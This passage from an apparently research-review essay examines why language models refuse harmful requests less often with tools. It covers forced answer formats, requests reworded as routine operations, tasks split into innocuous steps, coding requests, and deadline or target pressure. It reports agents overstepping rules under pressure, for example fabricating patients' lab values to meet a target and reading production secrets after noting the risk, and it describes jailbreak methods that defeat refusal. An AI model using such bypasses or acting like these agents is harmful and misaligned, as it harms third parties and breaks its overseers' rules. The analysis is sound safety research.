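If the tool-call format can defeat refusal by itself, other strict formats should weaken it too. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tests this with multiple-choice questions. The researchers posed 3,668 questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in two forms. The open form is the question alone, and the multiple-choice form adds four options and an instruction to reply with one letter.

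When the questions were open-ended, Llama refused about 10 percent of the time and Qwen about 1 percent. When the same questions were multiple-choice, both models answered almost all of them with a letter, including those Llama had refused in most of its ten open-ended attempts. They answered those questions correctly about as often as questions they had never refused.

The two forms differ in their options as well as their instructions, so the researchers kept the question and options fixed and varied only the instructions. They used 154 questions that Llama usually refused in the open form and got right in the other. They measured refusal by the probability that the reply starts with "I", which opened 99.5 percent of Llama's refusals but only 1.7 percent of its other answers.

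With the options but no format instruction, this probability was about 0.5. Telling the model that the question was multiple-choice left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding an instruction to give only a letter cut it to about 0.05. The effect was the same across three wordings of the instruction, and whether it appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. Qwen behaved similarly, though the researchers tested it on only 40 questions.

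This drop is unsurprising on its own, because the instruction forbids any reply except a letter. It shows that the model follows the format instead of refusing, as the format explanation predicts. The internal measurements are harder to reconcile with the last step of that explanation, which is that the model's response to harm stays the same and only the opening of its reply changes.

At layer 11, Llama's activations on open questions that it usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. On the multiple-choice versions, the similarity was 0.035 to 0.038, barely above the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The model settled on a letter only at layers 15 to 18. Its refusal signal was already weak by layer 11, so the choice of letter didn't simply override a strong refusal signal at the end. The two formats also differ in their options and system prompt, which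 may account for some of the drop. Because the direction separates refused from answered prompts, it might reflect the model's readiness to refuse more than its recognition of harm.

The researchers also switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.64, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads from the same layers had little effect. This supports some competition between the answer letters and refusal, but refusal recovered to only about a tenth of the strength it has without the format instruction, and in Qwen it didn't recover.

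Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, found a related effect with openly harmful requests across 14 models. They compared open questions with forms that made the model choose among harmful options and gave it no way to decline. Answers that gave only an option's letter didn't count as unsafe. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.0 percent on open questions to 31.0 percent when it was asked in Chinese to choose and explain, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from zero to 72.3 percent. GPT-5 reached only 1.7 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 only 5.7 percent.

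These models could write sentences, so the loss of a prose opening can't be the whole explanation. Asking a model to choose seems to turn the task into comparing options. When the form also required a concrete procedure, many models became safer again, and Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 78.0 to 6.0 percent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their forms also differ in how much pressure they put on the model to answer, so the study can't isolate one cause.

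Adding an option to refuse reduced unsafe answers to near zero in several of the stronger models. This suggests that some models were still able to refuse but had no permitted way to do so. Agent developers could try the same remedy by adding a refusal function to the tool schema, which the model could call to decline a request.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* also cites Gringras (2026), who found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions shifted safety scores on other benchmarks by 5 to 20 percentage points. None of the agent software in Gringras's study had as large an effect.

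Some systems enforce a format instead of requesting it. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) describes constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the required structure. Commercial providers including OpenAI have built this into their interfaces, according to *JSONSchemaBench* (2025). If the structure has no field where a refusal could go, the model can't refuse in words, even if it otherwise would have. An attacker who controls the format could exploit this. *JSONSchemaBench* compares such systems on speed, coverage and accuracy, but measurements of their effect on refusal are hard to find.

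### Refusals lost when the user asks for prose

The tool-exposure results of Rodríguez and colleagues seem to count against the format explanation. Many refusals disappeared when the prompt included tool schemas, even though the user still asked for an answer in plain English. A prose reply can include "I can't", so the tool-call format shouldn't have prevented a refusal.

Even so, the prompt may have made the model more likely to open with a tool call. Gong's neutral requests didn't ask for a call either, yet the model opened with one about 85 percent of the time. This tendency would also explain why tool calls, rather than harmful essays, mostly replaced the refusals lost at exposure.

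It might also explain why the agent prompt barely affected refusal when the models had no tools. If that prompt lacked a template for writing calls as well, Gong's results suggest that the models would almost never have opened with a call.

But the reply has a weak point. In Gong's experiments, a single verb such as "discuss" brought the probability of a call below half a percent. An explicit request for plain English should work at least as well, but in the KU Leuven experiment it often didn't. One possible reason is that AgentHarm's requests still tell the model to do things, such as find a hotel or send an email, and the request for prose comes afterwards, on a separate line. In Gong's experiments, such verbs left the call prior intact. The two studies also share only one model, Qwen3-8B, which kept most of its refusals at exposure. Gong's team didn't test Llama-3.1-8B, which lost far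 more of its refusals.

Researchers could test whether models tend to open with a tool call by giving them matched benign requests and telling them to answer in prose. If the models still open with calls, the tendency doesn't depend on harm. Researchers could also keep the tool schemas in the prompt but remove the format template. Refusals should then return if the tendency to open with a call had displaced them. Harmful answers in prose would mean that the schemas weaken refusal in some other way.

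The call prior must come from training, since a model has to learn what the opening token is for. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the related bias towards matching parameters comes from pretraining or from later training in tool use. If tool training creates or strengthens the call prior, the format and erosion explanations overlap. Training on harmless tool use could make a model more likely to open with a call while leaving its refusals in chat unchanged. That would widen the refusal gap without eroding refusal itself.

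## Harmful purposes hidden by ordinary operations

A harmful request may not look harmful to a model acting through tools, contrary to what the explanations so far assume. Sending a file or querying a table is the same operation in a fraud as in ordinary work, so a model that judges each operation separately has no reason to refuse.

A harmful purpose can become hard to see in several ways. A user who wants to raise a grade without the teacher's approval could say so, or could just ask the assistant to set one field in one student's record to "A". The second request asks for the same tool call but doesn't mention the missing approval, which is what makes the change wrong. A user could also split the work into several requests that each look harmless, or ask the assistant to write or change a program, so that the purpose lies in what the code does when it runs.

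A careful reader may still recognize the purpose of a reworded request. But if the steps of a harmful task arrive separately, the purpose may never appear in the model's context, and in that case training the model to refuse can't help it detect that purpose.

### Requests worded as operations

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* (ICML 2026) tests models on 1,040 pairs of prompts in 13 categories of harm. One prompt in each pair states a harmful request directly, and the other rewords it as a series of tool operations. The paper calls this rewording procedural abstraction. The table gives the percentage of requests refused.

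| Model | Stated directly | Worded as tool operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 85.2 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 76.9 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 69.9 |

Requests involving fraud and discrimination were among the most affected, with compliance rates above 50 percent, while refusal of hate speech stayed high. We would expect this difference if ordinary operations hide the harm. Fraud consists of payments and changes to records, which look normal out of context, but hateful text is still hateful when passed to a posting function.

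The researchers meant the prompts in each pair to differ only in wording, and a separate language model judged nearly all the pairs equivalent in meaning. But the tool wording also uses the vocabulary of tool calls, which could trigger a call prior like the one Gong and colleagues found. The drops in refusal also come from "agent-primed" conditions, but priming probably explains little of them, since an agent prompt without tools barely lowered refusal when Rodríguez and colleagues tested one. The call prior is harder to rule out, although it should have affected hate speech requests too.

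In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models comply more often when harmful requests are reworded as routine work. They wrote 30 harmful scenarios, each in an explicit and a routine version, and adapted 84 more from existing benchmarks, including AgentHarm. The models had no tools and only wrote replies, which GPT-4o-mini judged for compliance. Rewording raised compliance by 16 points in GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 24 points in DeepSeek-Chat. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was only 0.3 points (95 percent confidence interval −5.0 to 5.6).

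Rewording can therefore weaken refusal even when the model has no tools to call. It would widen the gap between chat and tool use only if people word requests to agents differently from requests to chatbots. That seems likely, but the wider gap would then come from the wording rather than from any effect of tools on the model.

The size of the effect depends on which judge scores the replies. Measured compliance was 13 to 28 points higher, depending on the model tested, when GPT-4o-mini was the judge than when Claude Haiku, the strictest of the three, was. When Claude Haiku re-scored a smaller sample, the effect disappeared for GPT-4o-mini as a tested model, while DeepSeek's effect stayed between 13 and 16 points under all three judges.

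It's also unclear how many of the reworded requests were still harmful. In one scenario, a request to transfer $5,000 to an attacker became a request to pay a vendor's invoice. The new prompt doesn't mention an attacker, so a model that pays the invoice hasn't necessarily overlooked anything. Before the researchers revised the 84 adapted pairs, a language model rated 74 as equivalent, 8 as partly equivalent and 2 as different. Nobody checked the original 30 pairs one by one, so some of the measured compliance may have been correct behavior.

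Another result suggests that the harm was often still detectable. In part of the study, a planning model passed the reworded tasks to a second model, which was told that the planner had validated and approved them. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek each complied with 60.0 percent of these tasks. When told to evaluate the task independently, GPT-4o-mini complied with 13.3 percent and DeepSeek with 23.3 percent. Such an instruction could also make a model more likely to refuse harmless tasks. But if the lower rates reflect recognition of harm, the models had enough information to refuse and often didn't use it until told to evaluate the task themselves.

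### Which part of a request holds back the call

If ordinary wording hides harm, some part of a harmful request must normally reveal it. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy looked for that part, using the same page-fetching tool as in their training experiment. They split each request into a topic, a requested operation, and a phrase that makes the request more specific. In a request to explain step by step how to produce a controlled substance, the substance is the topic, explaining how to produce it is the operation, and "step by step" is the phrase that adds specificity.

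Of the 296 harmful requests, 147 had three parts that could be separated in this way. GPT-4o wrote seven variants of each, replacing the topic or the operation with something neutral, removing the specificity, or combining these changes. The web address stayed the same in every variant. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the models called the tool.

| Original parts kept | Seven open models, average | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
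|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 95.2 |
| Topic | 84.8 | 98.0 | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| Specificity | 83.3 | 98.6 | 80.3 | 89.1 |
| Topic and specificity | 81.6 | 97.9 | 81.0 | 80.3 |
| Operation | 74.0 | 89.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |
| Operation and specificity | 70.6 | 89.7 | 34.7 | 61.2 |
| Topic and operation | 66.3 | 77.9 | 38.1 | 50.3 |
| All three | 48.8 | 46.9 | 25.9 | 22.4 |

To measure the effect of the operation, the researchers compared the four versions that keep it with the four that don't. If $\rho(A, B, C)$ is the call rate, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are 1 when the original topic, operation and specificity are present and 0 otherwise, the effect of neutralizing the operation is

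$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{A,\,C \in \{0,1\}}\big[\rho(A,0,C) - \rho(A,1,C)\big].$$

For the open models, the average was 84.0 percent without the operation and 64.9 percent with it, a difference of 19 points. The corresponding differences were 8 points for the topic and 7 for the specificity. In the three closed models, the operation's effect was greater, at 23 to 51 points, and again larger than the effects of topic and specificity.

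The effect of each part depends on the others, which these averages don't show. Restoring the harmful topic lowers the open models' call rate by less than 2 points when the operation is neutral, but by 22 points when the original operation and specificity are in place. A dangerous topic therefore matters mainly when the user also asks the model to do something dangerous with it. Neutralizing only the operation in the full request raises the open models' call rate from 48.8 to 81.6 percent, and GPT-4.1's from 46.9 to 97.9 percent.

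The effect varied widely between the open models. It was 40.1 points in Llama-3.2-3B but only 2.6 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, which called the tool for at least 95 percent of requests in every version, so its rate had little room to rise. In Mistral-7B the effect was reversed, at 6.1 points, but this model seldom called the tool in any version.

A separate control tested whether the topic explained the models' restraint. GPT-4o rewrote all 296 requests to ask for something protective, educational, or useful for checking facts or countering a harmful message, but kept the subject and the web address. Six of the seven models called the tool for 99.7 to 100 percent of the rewritten requests, compared with 44 to 90 percent of the harmful originals. Mistral-7B was again the exception, at 33.4 percent. A sensitive subject alone therefore can't explain the other six models' restraint.

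Models, then, refuse to make a call largely because the operation is plainly harmful. If a user words the request so that the operation looks ordinary, most of those refusals disappear. This would explain why refusals fell so much in the ICML study for fraud requests, which were worded as payments and record updates. Filtering requests by topic would be a poor defense, since it would block the protective requests and could miss harmful ones that never mention a sensitive subject.

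But making an operation neutral also changes what the user wants. A request to describe a controlled substance may be acceptable, and in that case fetching a page for it is not a failure. The experiment shows which words the models respond to, but it is only indirect evidence of what they would do if a user hid a harmful purpose behind neutral words. Nawal and colleagues warn that the variants also differ in vocabulary, in how actionable they are, and sometimes in how natural they sound. They therefore don't claim to have isolated the effect of harmful meaning, and they call for matched requests written by people.

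The division into parts was also imperfect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed 134 of the 147 requests and accepted all three parts in only 86. Restricting the analysis to those 86 barely changed the results, with effects of 19.1, 7.8 and 7.1 points. A bigger limitation is that the tool only reads a page. Wording may matter less when the call is obviously harmful, such as when its arguments contain a threat, and may matter more when the call is a routine payment.

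### Purposes spread over several steps

Models have even less evidence of a harmful purpose when they see only one step at a time. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. Agents carry out these tasks on working databases, file stores and messaging systems. The researchers gave seven models each task as a single request, and then as a series of about six smaller ones.

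Six of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3 to 96.4 percent of the whole tasks and 5.5 to 16.6 percent of the divided ones. A task counted as refused if the model declined any step, so the models had more chances to refuse a divided task. The six fully completed at most 2.8 percent of the whole tasks but 42.7 to 68.3 percent of the divided ones. The seventh model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused 23.8 percent of the whole tasks and 1.8 percent of the divided ones.

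Most failures to complete divided tasks came from mistakes in operating the software. The researchers attributed some of the failures by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to overthinking.

The drop in refusal is far larger than in most experiments that only add tools, but this experiment measured something different. Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the conversation before each step, to imitate someone who uses a different account each time, so the model never had the whole task in view. Three safety classifiers, which were also given each step alone, labeled about 97 percent of the steps benign. Refusing such steps would mean refusing a great deal of ordinary work, and a chat model answering isolated questions would face the same problem.

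Kothamasu and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 report of an espionage campaign in which attackers divided a cyberattack into phases and had Claude Code, the company's coding agent, work on them in separate interactions. Defending against this kind of misuse requires a record that links the steps, perhaps kept by the developer, but even that may fail if the attacker uses several accounts or models.

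In most tests of the refusal gap, by contrast, the model reads the whole request and then splits the work into steps on its own. Its first tool call may be as innocent as a hotel search, but the reason for the search is still in the context, so missing information can't explain why a model goes ahead.

In experiments by Liu, Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini complied in 78.6 percent of cases when a Claude planner had written the steps for it, compared with 64.4 percent when it received reworded requests directly. The researchers conclude that a planner protects by refusing, and that the steps it does write can make the other model more likely to comply. The comparison is uneven, though, because Claude had refused nearly half of the plain requests, and the ones it let through were presumably milder.

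### Refusal of malicious coding requests

Code could also hide a harmful purpose, since a malicious program may consist entirely of ordinary file and network operations. The evidence on whether it does is contradictory. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of benchmarks from 2023 to 2025, reports that in RMCBench, 11 models refused 40.4 percent of malicious requests written in ordinary language but only 11.5 percent of those that started from existing code. In RedCode, by contrast, 19 models tested as coding agents rejected risky requests more often when they came as code than when they came in ordinary language.

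These results mostly concern older models, and developers' tests of newer ones show higher refusal rates. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the model's system card, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 handled 99.78 percent of prohibited requests correctly in Anthropic's standard chat test. The model also refused all 150 malicious requests in an agentic coding test, so for this model at least, moving to coding didn't by itself weaken refusal. It did worse in a separate Claude Code test that included requests for malware, according to the news report *Anthropic's new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle*.

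Later models vary in how often they refuse malicious requests in that setting. Claude Mythos Preview refused 96.72 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.94 percent, according to *Claude Code*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. The test conditions differed, since only Sonnet 4.6 had an extra reminder in its prompt. Sonnet 4.6 did better on legitimate and dual-use tasks, succeeding on 97.47 percent compared with 92.75 percent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes a similar trade-off in Claude Sonnet 5, which refuses malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones.

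The difference between the nearly perfect chat score and 81 or 97 percent isn't a reliable measure of a refusal gap because the requests differ. Attackers and defenders use many of the same tools, so cybersecurity requests may be harder to judge than the average prohibited request.

Young and Moody (2026) identify a related problem in *Code as a Weapon*. Many public benchmarks mix requests for working malicious software with requests for information about attacks, and a model might reasonably treat the two differently. Of the 6,675 prompts they sorted from eight collections, 4,748 were requests for software and 1,923 were requests for information. They conclude that researchers can't yet tell whether coding models refuse more or less than chat assistants.

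Testing single requests may also miss some failures. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026) warns that a model that refuses a harmful prompt in isolation may not refuse when the same aim is part of an ordinary coding session with several turns. If so, coding agents are vulnerable for much the same reason as the agents that received divided tasks, and the use of code may contribute little to the problem.

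### When the purpose is in plain view

Hidden purposes can't explain the whole refusal gap, because models also carry out openly harmful requests. AgentHarm's tasks state their harmful aims, yet all eight models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested refused them less often with tools than without. Even in the factorial experiment, where the harmful operation is expected to make models less likely to call the tool, the open models called it for almost half of the requests that kept all three parts.

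Models that process images show a smaller effect of the same kind. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, every model's rate of failing to refuse harmful requests was higher with tools than without them on each of three benchmarks, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate without tools, but its rate rose from 13.6 percent to 18.1 percent with them. The benchmarks were the same in both conditions, so more innocent wording can't explain the increase.

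Someone who favors this explanation could reply that the model itself obscures the harmful purpose. Given tools, it might convert even an openly harmful request into a list of operations and then judge only those. This version could apply to AgentHarm, but it requires the stronger assumption that the model loses track of a harm it has just read about. Only measurements of the model's internal state can test that directly.

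The role of wording is easier to test. Researchers could write two versions of each harmful request, one that states the purpose openly and one that describes only ordinary operations. After checking that human readers can still infer the purpose from the second version, they could give both to the same models with and without tools. If tools weaken refusal by making requests look routine, they should have little effect on requests that already look routine. If tools lower refusal equally for both versions, wording and tools weaken it separately. The test requires models to refuse a fair share of the reworded requests without tools, because otherwise there would be few refusals for tools to reduce.

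Hidden purposes may already be the larger problem for the newest models. The six models that refused about nine in ten of Kothamasu's whole tasks had working tools, but those tasks were unusually blatant. On OpenAgentSafety, an older benchmark, three of the seven agents refused only 11 to 29 percent of tasks, and two of those three were among the six models with high refusal rates on Kothamasu's tasks. A high refusal rate on blatant requests is therefore weak evidence of how the same agent will treat a harmful request that resembles its normal work.

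## Pressure to finish the task

Developers usually give an agent a job to finish, which may come with a deadline or a target. In the system prompt, they tell it to be useful and to use its tools. If finishing the job conflicts with avoiding harm, this pressure could lead the model to make a tool call for a request it would have refused in chat.

The idea comes from Wei and colleagues, who called it competing objectives. They pointed out that developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and that a prompt can make safety conflict with the other two goals. In one of their attacks, the user tells GPT-4 to begin its answer with an eager phrase and then makes a harmful request. GPT-4 begins as instructed because training penalizes refusing harmless instructions, and after that opening, a refusal is an unlikely continuation. When they replaced the eager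 phrase with "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful content. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reduces the conflict to two goals, being helpful and being safe.

A simple inequality helps separate the versions of this explanation. Suppose a model takes a harmful action instead of refusing when

$$w\,T > \lambda\,H,$$

where $T$ is how far the action advances the task, $H$ is the harm the model registers, and $w$ and $\lambda$ are the weights it gives them. Models don't literally compute this, but it distinguishes two ways for safety to lose. Pressure could raise $w$ until the task outweighs a harm that the model still registers. Or concentrating on the task could make the model overlook the harm, so that $H$ itself shrinks. In that case the task has crowded out the harm.

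The pressure can come from the system prompt, from a stated goal or metric, or from work the agent has already begun. Researchers have studied the first two much more than the third.

### System prompts that urge caution or tool use

Two studies gave models tools under three kinds of system prompt: a neutral one, one with safety reminders, and one that encouraged tool use. Gupta and colleagues took the requests that models refused in chat and measured the share that led to an unsafe call with tools, which they called conditioned divergence. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six frontier models in February 2026 and counted all runs with a forbidden call. The table gives both measures in percent. They aren't comparable, but lower is safer in both.

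| Study | Model | Neutral | Safety reminder | Tool use encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 63 | 39 | 58 |
| | Mistral-7B | 25 | 23 | 49 |
| | Command-R7B | 8 | 4 | 18 |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 25 | 3 | 20 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 37 | 11 | 25 |
| Cartagena and Teixeira | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 69 | 27 | 84 |
| | Grok 4.1 Fast | 67 | 43 | 76 |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 | 62 | 50 |
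| | Kimi K2.5 | 70 | 36 | 75 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 77 | 40 | 85 |

Safety reminders lowered the rate of forbidden calls in all 11 models, while encouraging tool use raised it in only seven. The reminders also had larger effects, cutting the rate by 15 to 42 points among the six frontier models. Encouragement raised it in five of those six, by 5 to 15 points, and the increases in Claude and Kimi were too small to remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

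Encouragement may have done little because the neutral prompt already contained some. In Cartagena and Teixeira's study, the neutral prompt included an instruction to use the available tools to help with the user's request. GLM was already making forbidden calls in 77 percent of runs, so its rate couldn't rise much further. But this doesn't explain why the rates of Gemma and Llama fell in the other study, where they had plenty of room to rise. Each figure in that study is based on at most 128 requests, and the set of requests refused in chat differs between system prompts, so small differences such as Qwen's 5 points could easily be noise.

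DeepSeek's rate fell because the prompt that encouraged tool use made it use tools less. It averaged 1.8 calls per run, down from 3.4, and made none in 35 percent of runs, up from 7 percent. Among runs with at least one call, the share without a forbidden call rose only from 14 to 22 percent. Cartagena and Teixeira couldn't explain why DeepSeek avoided tools. Differences in tool use also account for most of Claude's lead under the neutral prompt, where Claude called no tools in 74 percent of runs.

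Encouraging tool use is also different from pressing a model to finish a task. On harmless control requests, the six models made forbidden calls 1.8 percent of the time under the neutral prompt and 7.7 percent under the encouraging one. Because the requests were harmless, the encouraging prompt can't have overcome a refusal. It seems to have made the models call tools more indiscriminately, much as a stronger prior toward calling tools would.

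The reminders are better evidence that helpfulness and safety compete. GPT-5.2's forbidden calls fell from 69 to 27 percent on the same requests with the same tools, so the model was able to avoid forbidden calls in many cases where it normally made them. The reminder may have raised $\lambda$. But it also told the model to verify that an action was authorized and to explain any refusal instead of proceeding, and the model may have followed these instructions as it would any others.

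Gupta and colleagues also added pressure to the user's request, for example by having the user claim to be a general counsel with full access rights. Conditioned divergence rose from 52 to 66 percent in Qwen and from 29 to 35 percent in Mistral, didn't change in Llama or Command-R, and fell slightly in Gemma. These changes are small compared with the divergence under ordinary phrasing, so hostile pressure from the user can't be the main cause of the gap on this benchmark.

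### Deadlines and targets

Two benchmarks increase the pressure to reach a goal while keeping the tools the same. In both, the agent has to decide whether to reach the goal by harmful means. This tests whether pressure can override a rule in the agent's instructions, but it doesn't measure refusal of harmful requests, because the goal itself is harmless.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and AI systems that copy themselves or acquire resources. The agent has a safe tool and a forbidden one. Its instructions present both as ways to complete the task and describe the damage the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always fails with an error message that reports a fault in the software behind it, so only the forbidden tool can complete the task.

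An agent that hasn't used the forbidden tool then receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, whose senders range from automated systems to top executives. Each series applies one kind of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, the prospect of more power, threats to the agent itself, or signs that oversight is weak. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which selected models used the forbidden tool.

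| Model | Before any pressure | By the end of the messages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 75.2 |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6 | 46.9 |

The first four models looked almost equally safe before the messages began, but by the end their rates ranged from 10.5 to 77.8 percent, a difference that a test without pressure would not have shown.

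Pressure may not account for the whole increase. The agents had up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 144 more afterwards, and a single forbidden call at any point counted against them. They also saw the safe tool fail repeatedly. The comparison had no group that received a neutral message such as "please continue" over the same number of rounds, so it can't separate the effect of pressure from the effects of repeated failure and extra opportunities to make a forbidden call.

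Sehwag and colleagues note that many forbidden calls came right after a pressure message, including over 90 percent of those by GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B figure is hard to reconcile with its other results, because it used the forbidden tool in 57.8 percent of scenarios with no pressure and in 75.2 percent by the end, so most of its failures didn't need a pressure message. The count of calls after pressure messages may include those made right after the initial task message.

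Wording that makes an operation look ordinary can add to the effect of pressure. When the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, average use by the end of the messages rose from 46.9 to 64.2 percent, even though the instructions still described the damage. In OpenAI's o4-mini, use rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 office and laboratory tasks with a performance target. The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, now includes models from 2026. In one task, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial needs to invite 50 eligible people, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualify. An agent running MiniMax-M2.7 decided that the other 25 patients' lab results were probably data entry errors and replaced them with invented values that met the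 cutoff.

Each task has two versions with the same files and tools. The incentivized version mentions the benefits of reaching the target, and the mandated version tells the agent it must reach the target. A panel of AI judges scored each run, and the researchers counted the run as a violation if its median score indicated deliberate misconduct.

Overall violation rates ranged from zero in Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent in Grok 4.20. Across the 12 models, 473 pairs of runs produced scores for both versions. In these pairs, the direct order raised the violation rate only modestly, from about 29 percent of incentivized runs to 34 percent of mandated ones. The agent broke the rules in both versions in 109 pairs, only in the mandated version in 50, and only in the incentivized version in 30.

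Under the order, gpt-oss-120b's violation rate rose from 27.5 to 45.0 percent, while GPT-5.5's fell from 25.0 to 17.5 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that a blunt demand can trigger a model's refusal training. If so, more pressure won't always make a model less safe. But GPT-5.5's drop amounts to only three scenarios, and the two other models that did better under the order improved by only one or two.

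Both versions include a target, so the benchmark can't measure how often the same agents would break the rules without one. That comparison is needed to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that a performance target alone can cause models to override safety constraints. Other features of the scenario may matter more than how forcefully the prompt states the goal. Models manipulated data in 66.7 percent of runs when preparing it for a journal submission, but in 4.5 percent on a technically similar task for a government grant renewal.

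Wei and colleagues argued that larger models won't resolve the conflict between objectives, because it comes from what developers train models to do. Newer results also suggest that more advanced models aren't necessarily safer. On ODCV-Bench, the violation rate rose from 6.3 percent in GPT-5.1 to 21.2 percent in GPT-5.5, and from 40.0 percent in Grok 4.1 to 62.8 percent in Grok 4.20. On PropensityBench, a model's general ability was almost unrelated to how often it used the forbidden tool. But Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, so a model can avoid violations despite this conflict, at least on these tasks.

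### Work already under way

Wei and colleagues noted that a model that has begun an answer tends to continue it. An agent that has completed several steps might also tend to keep going. In the inequality, each finished step could raise the value of the next one, because stopping would waste the work already done.

PropensityBench comes closest to testing this, because the agent keeps its full history of failed attempts as the pressure grows. When models used the forbidden tool, they did so at an average pressure level of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 12, after about three attempts with the safe tool. If the amount of work already done were the main cause, we might expect more of the forbidden tool use to come late. But the models may have used the tool early in the scenarios where they were most likely to use it, which would hide a slower effect of accumulated work in the other scenarios.

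In the full AgentHarm runs by Rodríguez and colleagues, most models refused about as often over a whole task as in a single reply. This could mean that starting a harmful task made them unlikely to stop, or just that they would have complied anyway. Llama-3.1-8B refused more often over the whole task, so starting a harmful task doesn't always commit a model to finishing it.

A cleaner test would compare three groups of agents, all asked to take the same harmful step. The first group would get the request at the start of a task, the second after several harmless steps toward the same goal, and the third after the same number of unrelated steps. If agents refused less often after the related steps than after the unrelated ones, the cause would be progress on the task and not just a longer context.

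### Reasoning about harm under pressure

Models' written reasoning often shows that they still consider the harm when under pressure to finish a task, which does not fit the idea that pressure makes them stop thinking about it. Cartagena and Teixeira used a keyword classifier to sort 4,972 runs with forbidden calls. In 222 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 254 such runs, the model acknowledged the risk and then acted anyway.

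In one run under the prompt that encouraged tool use, Claude recognized that the user was trying to manipulate it into ignoring security policies and wrote that it shouldn't help bypass them. It then decided that using the tools was legitimate because they had their own access controls, and tried to read four production secrets, including a database password. Claude had recognized the harm before it proceeded, so the pressure to finish the task seems to have outweighed its concern about harm rather than crowded it out.

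DeepSeek's results are some evidence for the opposite pattern. It complied with no sign of resistance in 39 percent of its runs with forbidden calls, and in 57 percent when the system prompt encouraged tool use. Cartagena and Teixeira think the prompt may have reduced deliberation. But the same prompt also made DeepSeek avoid tools more often, so the remaining failures may have come from a different mix of requests. Nobody systematically checked the classifier against human judgments, and it may have counted ordinary legal terms such as "privilege" as reasoning about risk.

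Models also identify the problem when researchers ask about it separately. In PropensityBench, they identified the forbidden tool as off limits in over 99 percent of scenarios. On ODCV-Bench, the 11 models with violations later rated 61 to 96 percent of their own violating runs as unethical. These answers rule out ignorance of the rules in most cases. They don't show that a model was considering the rule when it acted, because a direct question about ethics draws attention to concerns that the task might have distracted it from.

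Li and colleagues propose that an agent sometimes focuses so strongly on its goal that it fails to retrieve the relevant safety rules. They call this constraint collapse and illustrate it with case studies. However, a transcript that never mentions a rule is weak evidence that the agent failed to retrieve it, because written reasoning often leaves out what influenced a decision. Cartagena and Teixeira cite earlier work in which models mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20 percent of cases.

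None of these experiments measured the model's attention while changing the pressure. Arditi and colleagues did see attention move away from a harmful request, but they caused this with a string of optimized nonsense rather than a deadline or a goal. "Crowding out" describes how some agents behave, but it hasn't yet been demonstrated as a mechanism. To test it, researchers could keep the request and tools fixed, add pressure, and measure both attention to the harmful words and the strength of the harm signal. If both stayed the same while harmful tool calls increased, the model would still be detecting the harm but giving more weight to the task.

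### Why pressure might matter more with tools

In the KU Leuven results, an agent prompt barely changed refusal in models without tools, which suggests that telling a model to act is not enough to weaken refusal. That prompt had no deadline or target, so stronger pressure might have had more effect. But the attacks on GPT-4 suggest that pressure can weaken refusal just as much in chat. If so, pressure makes a model less safe in both settings and doesn't explain why refusal is weaker during tool use.

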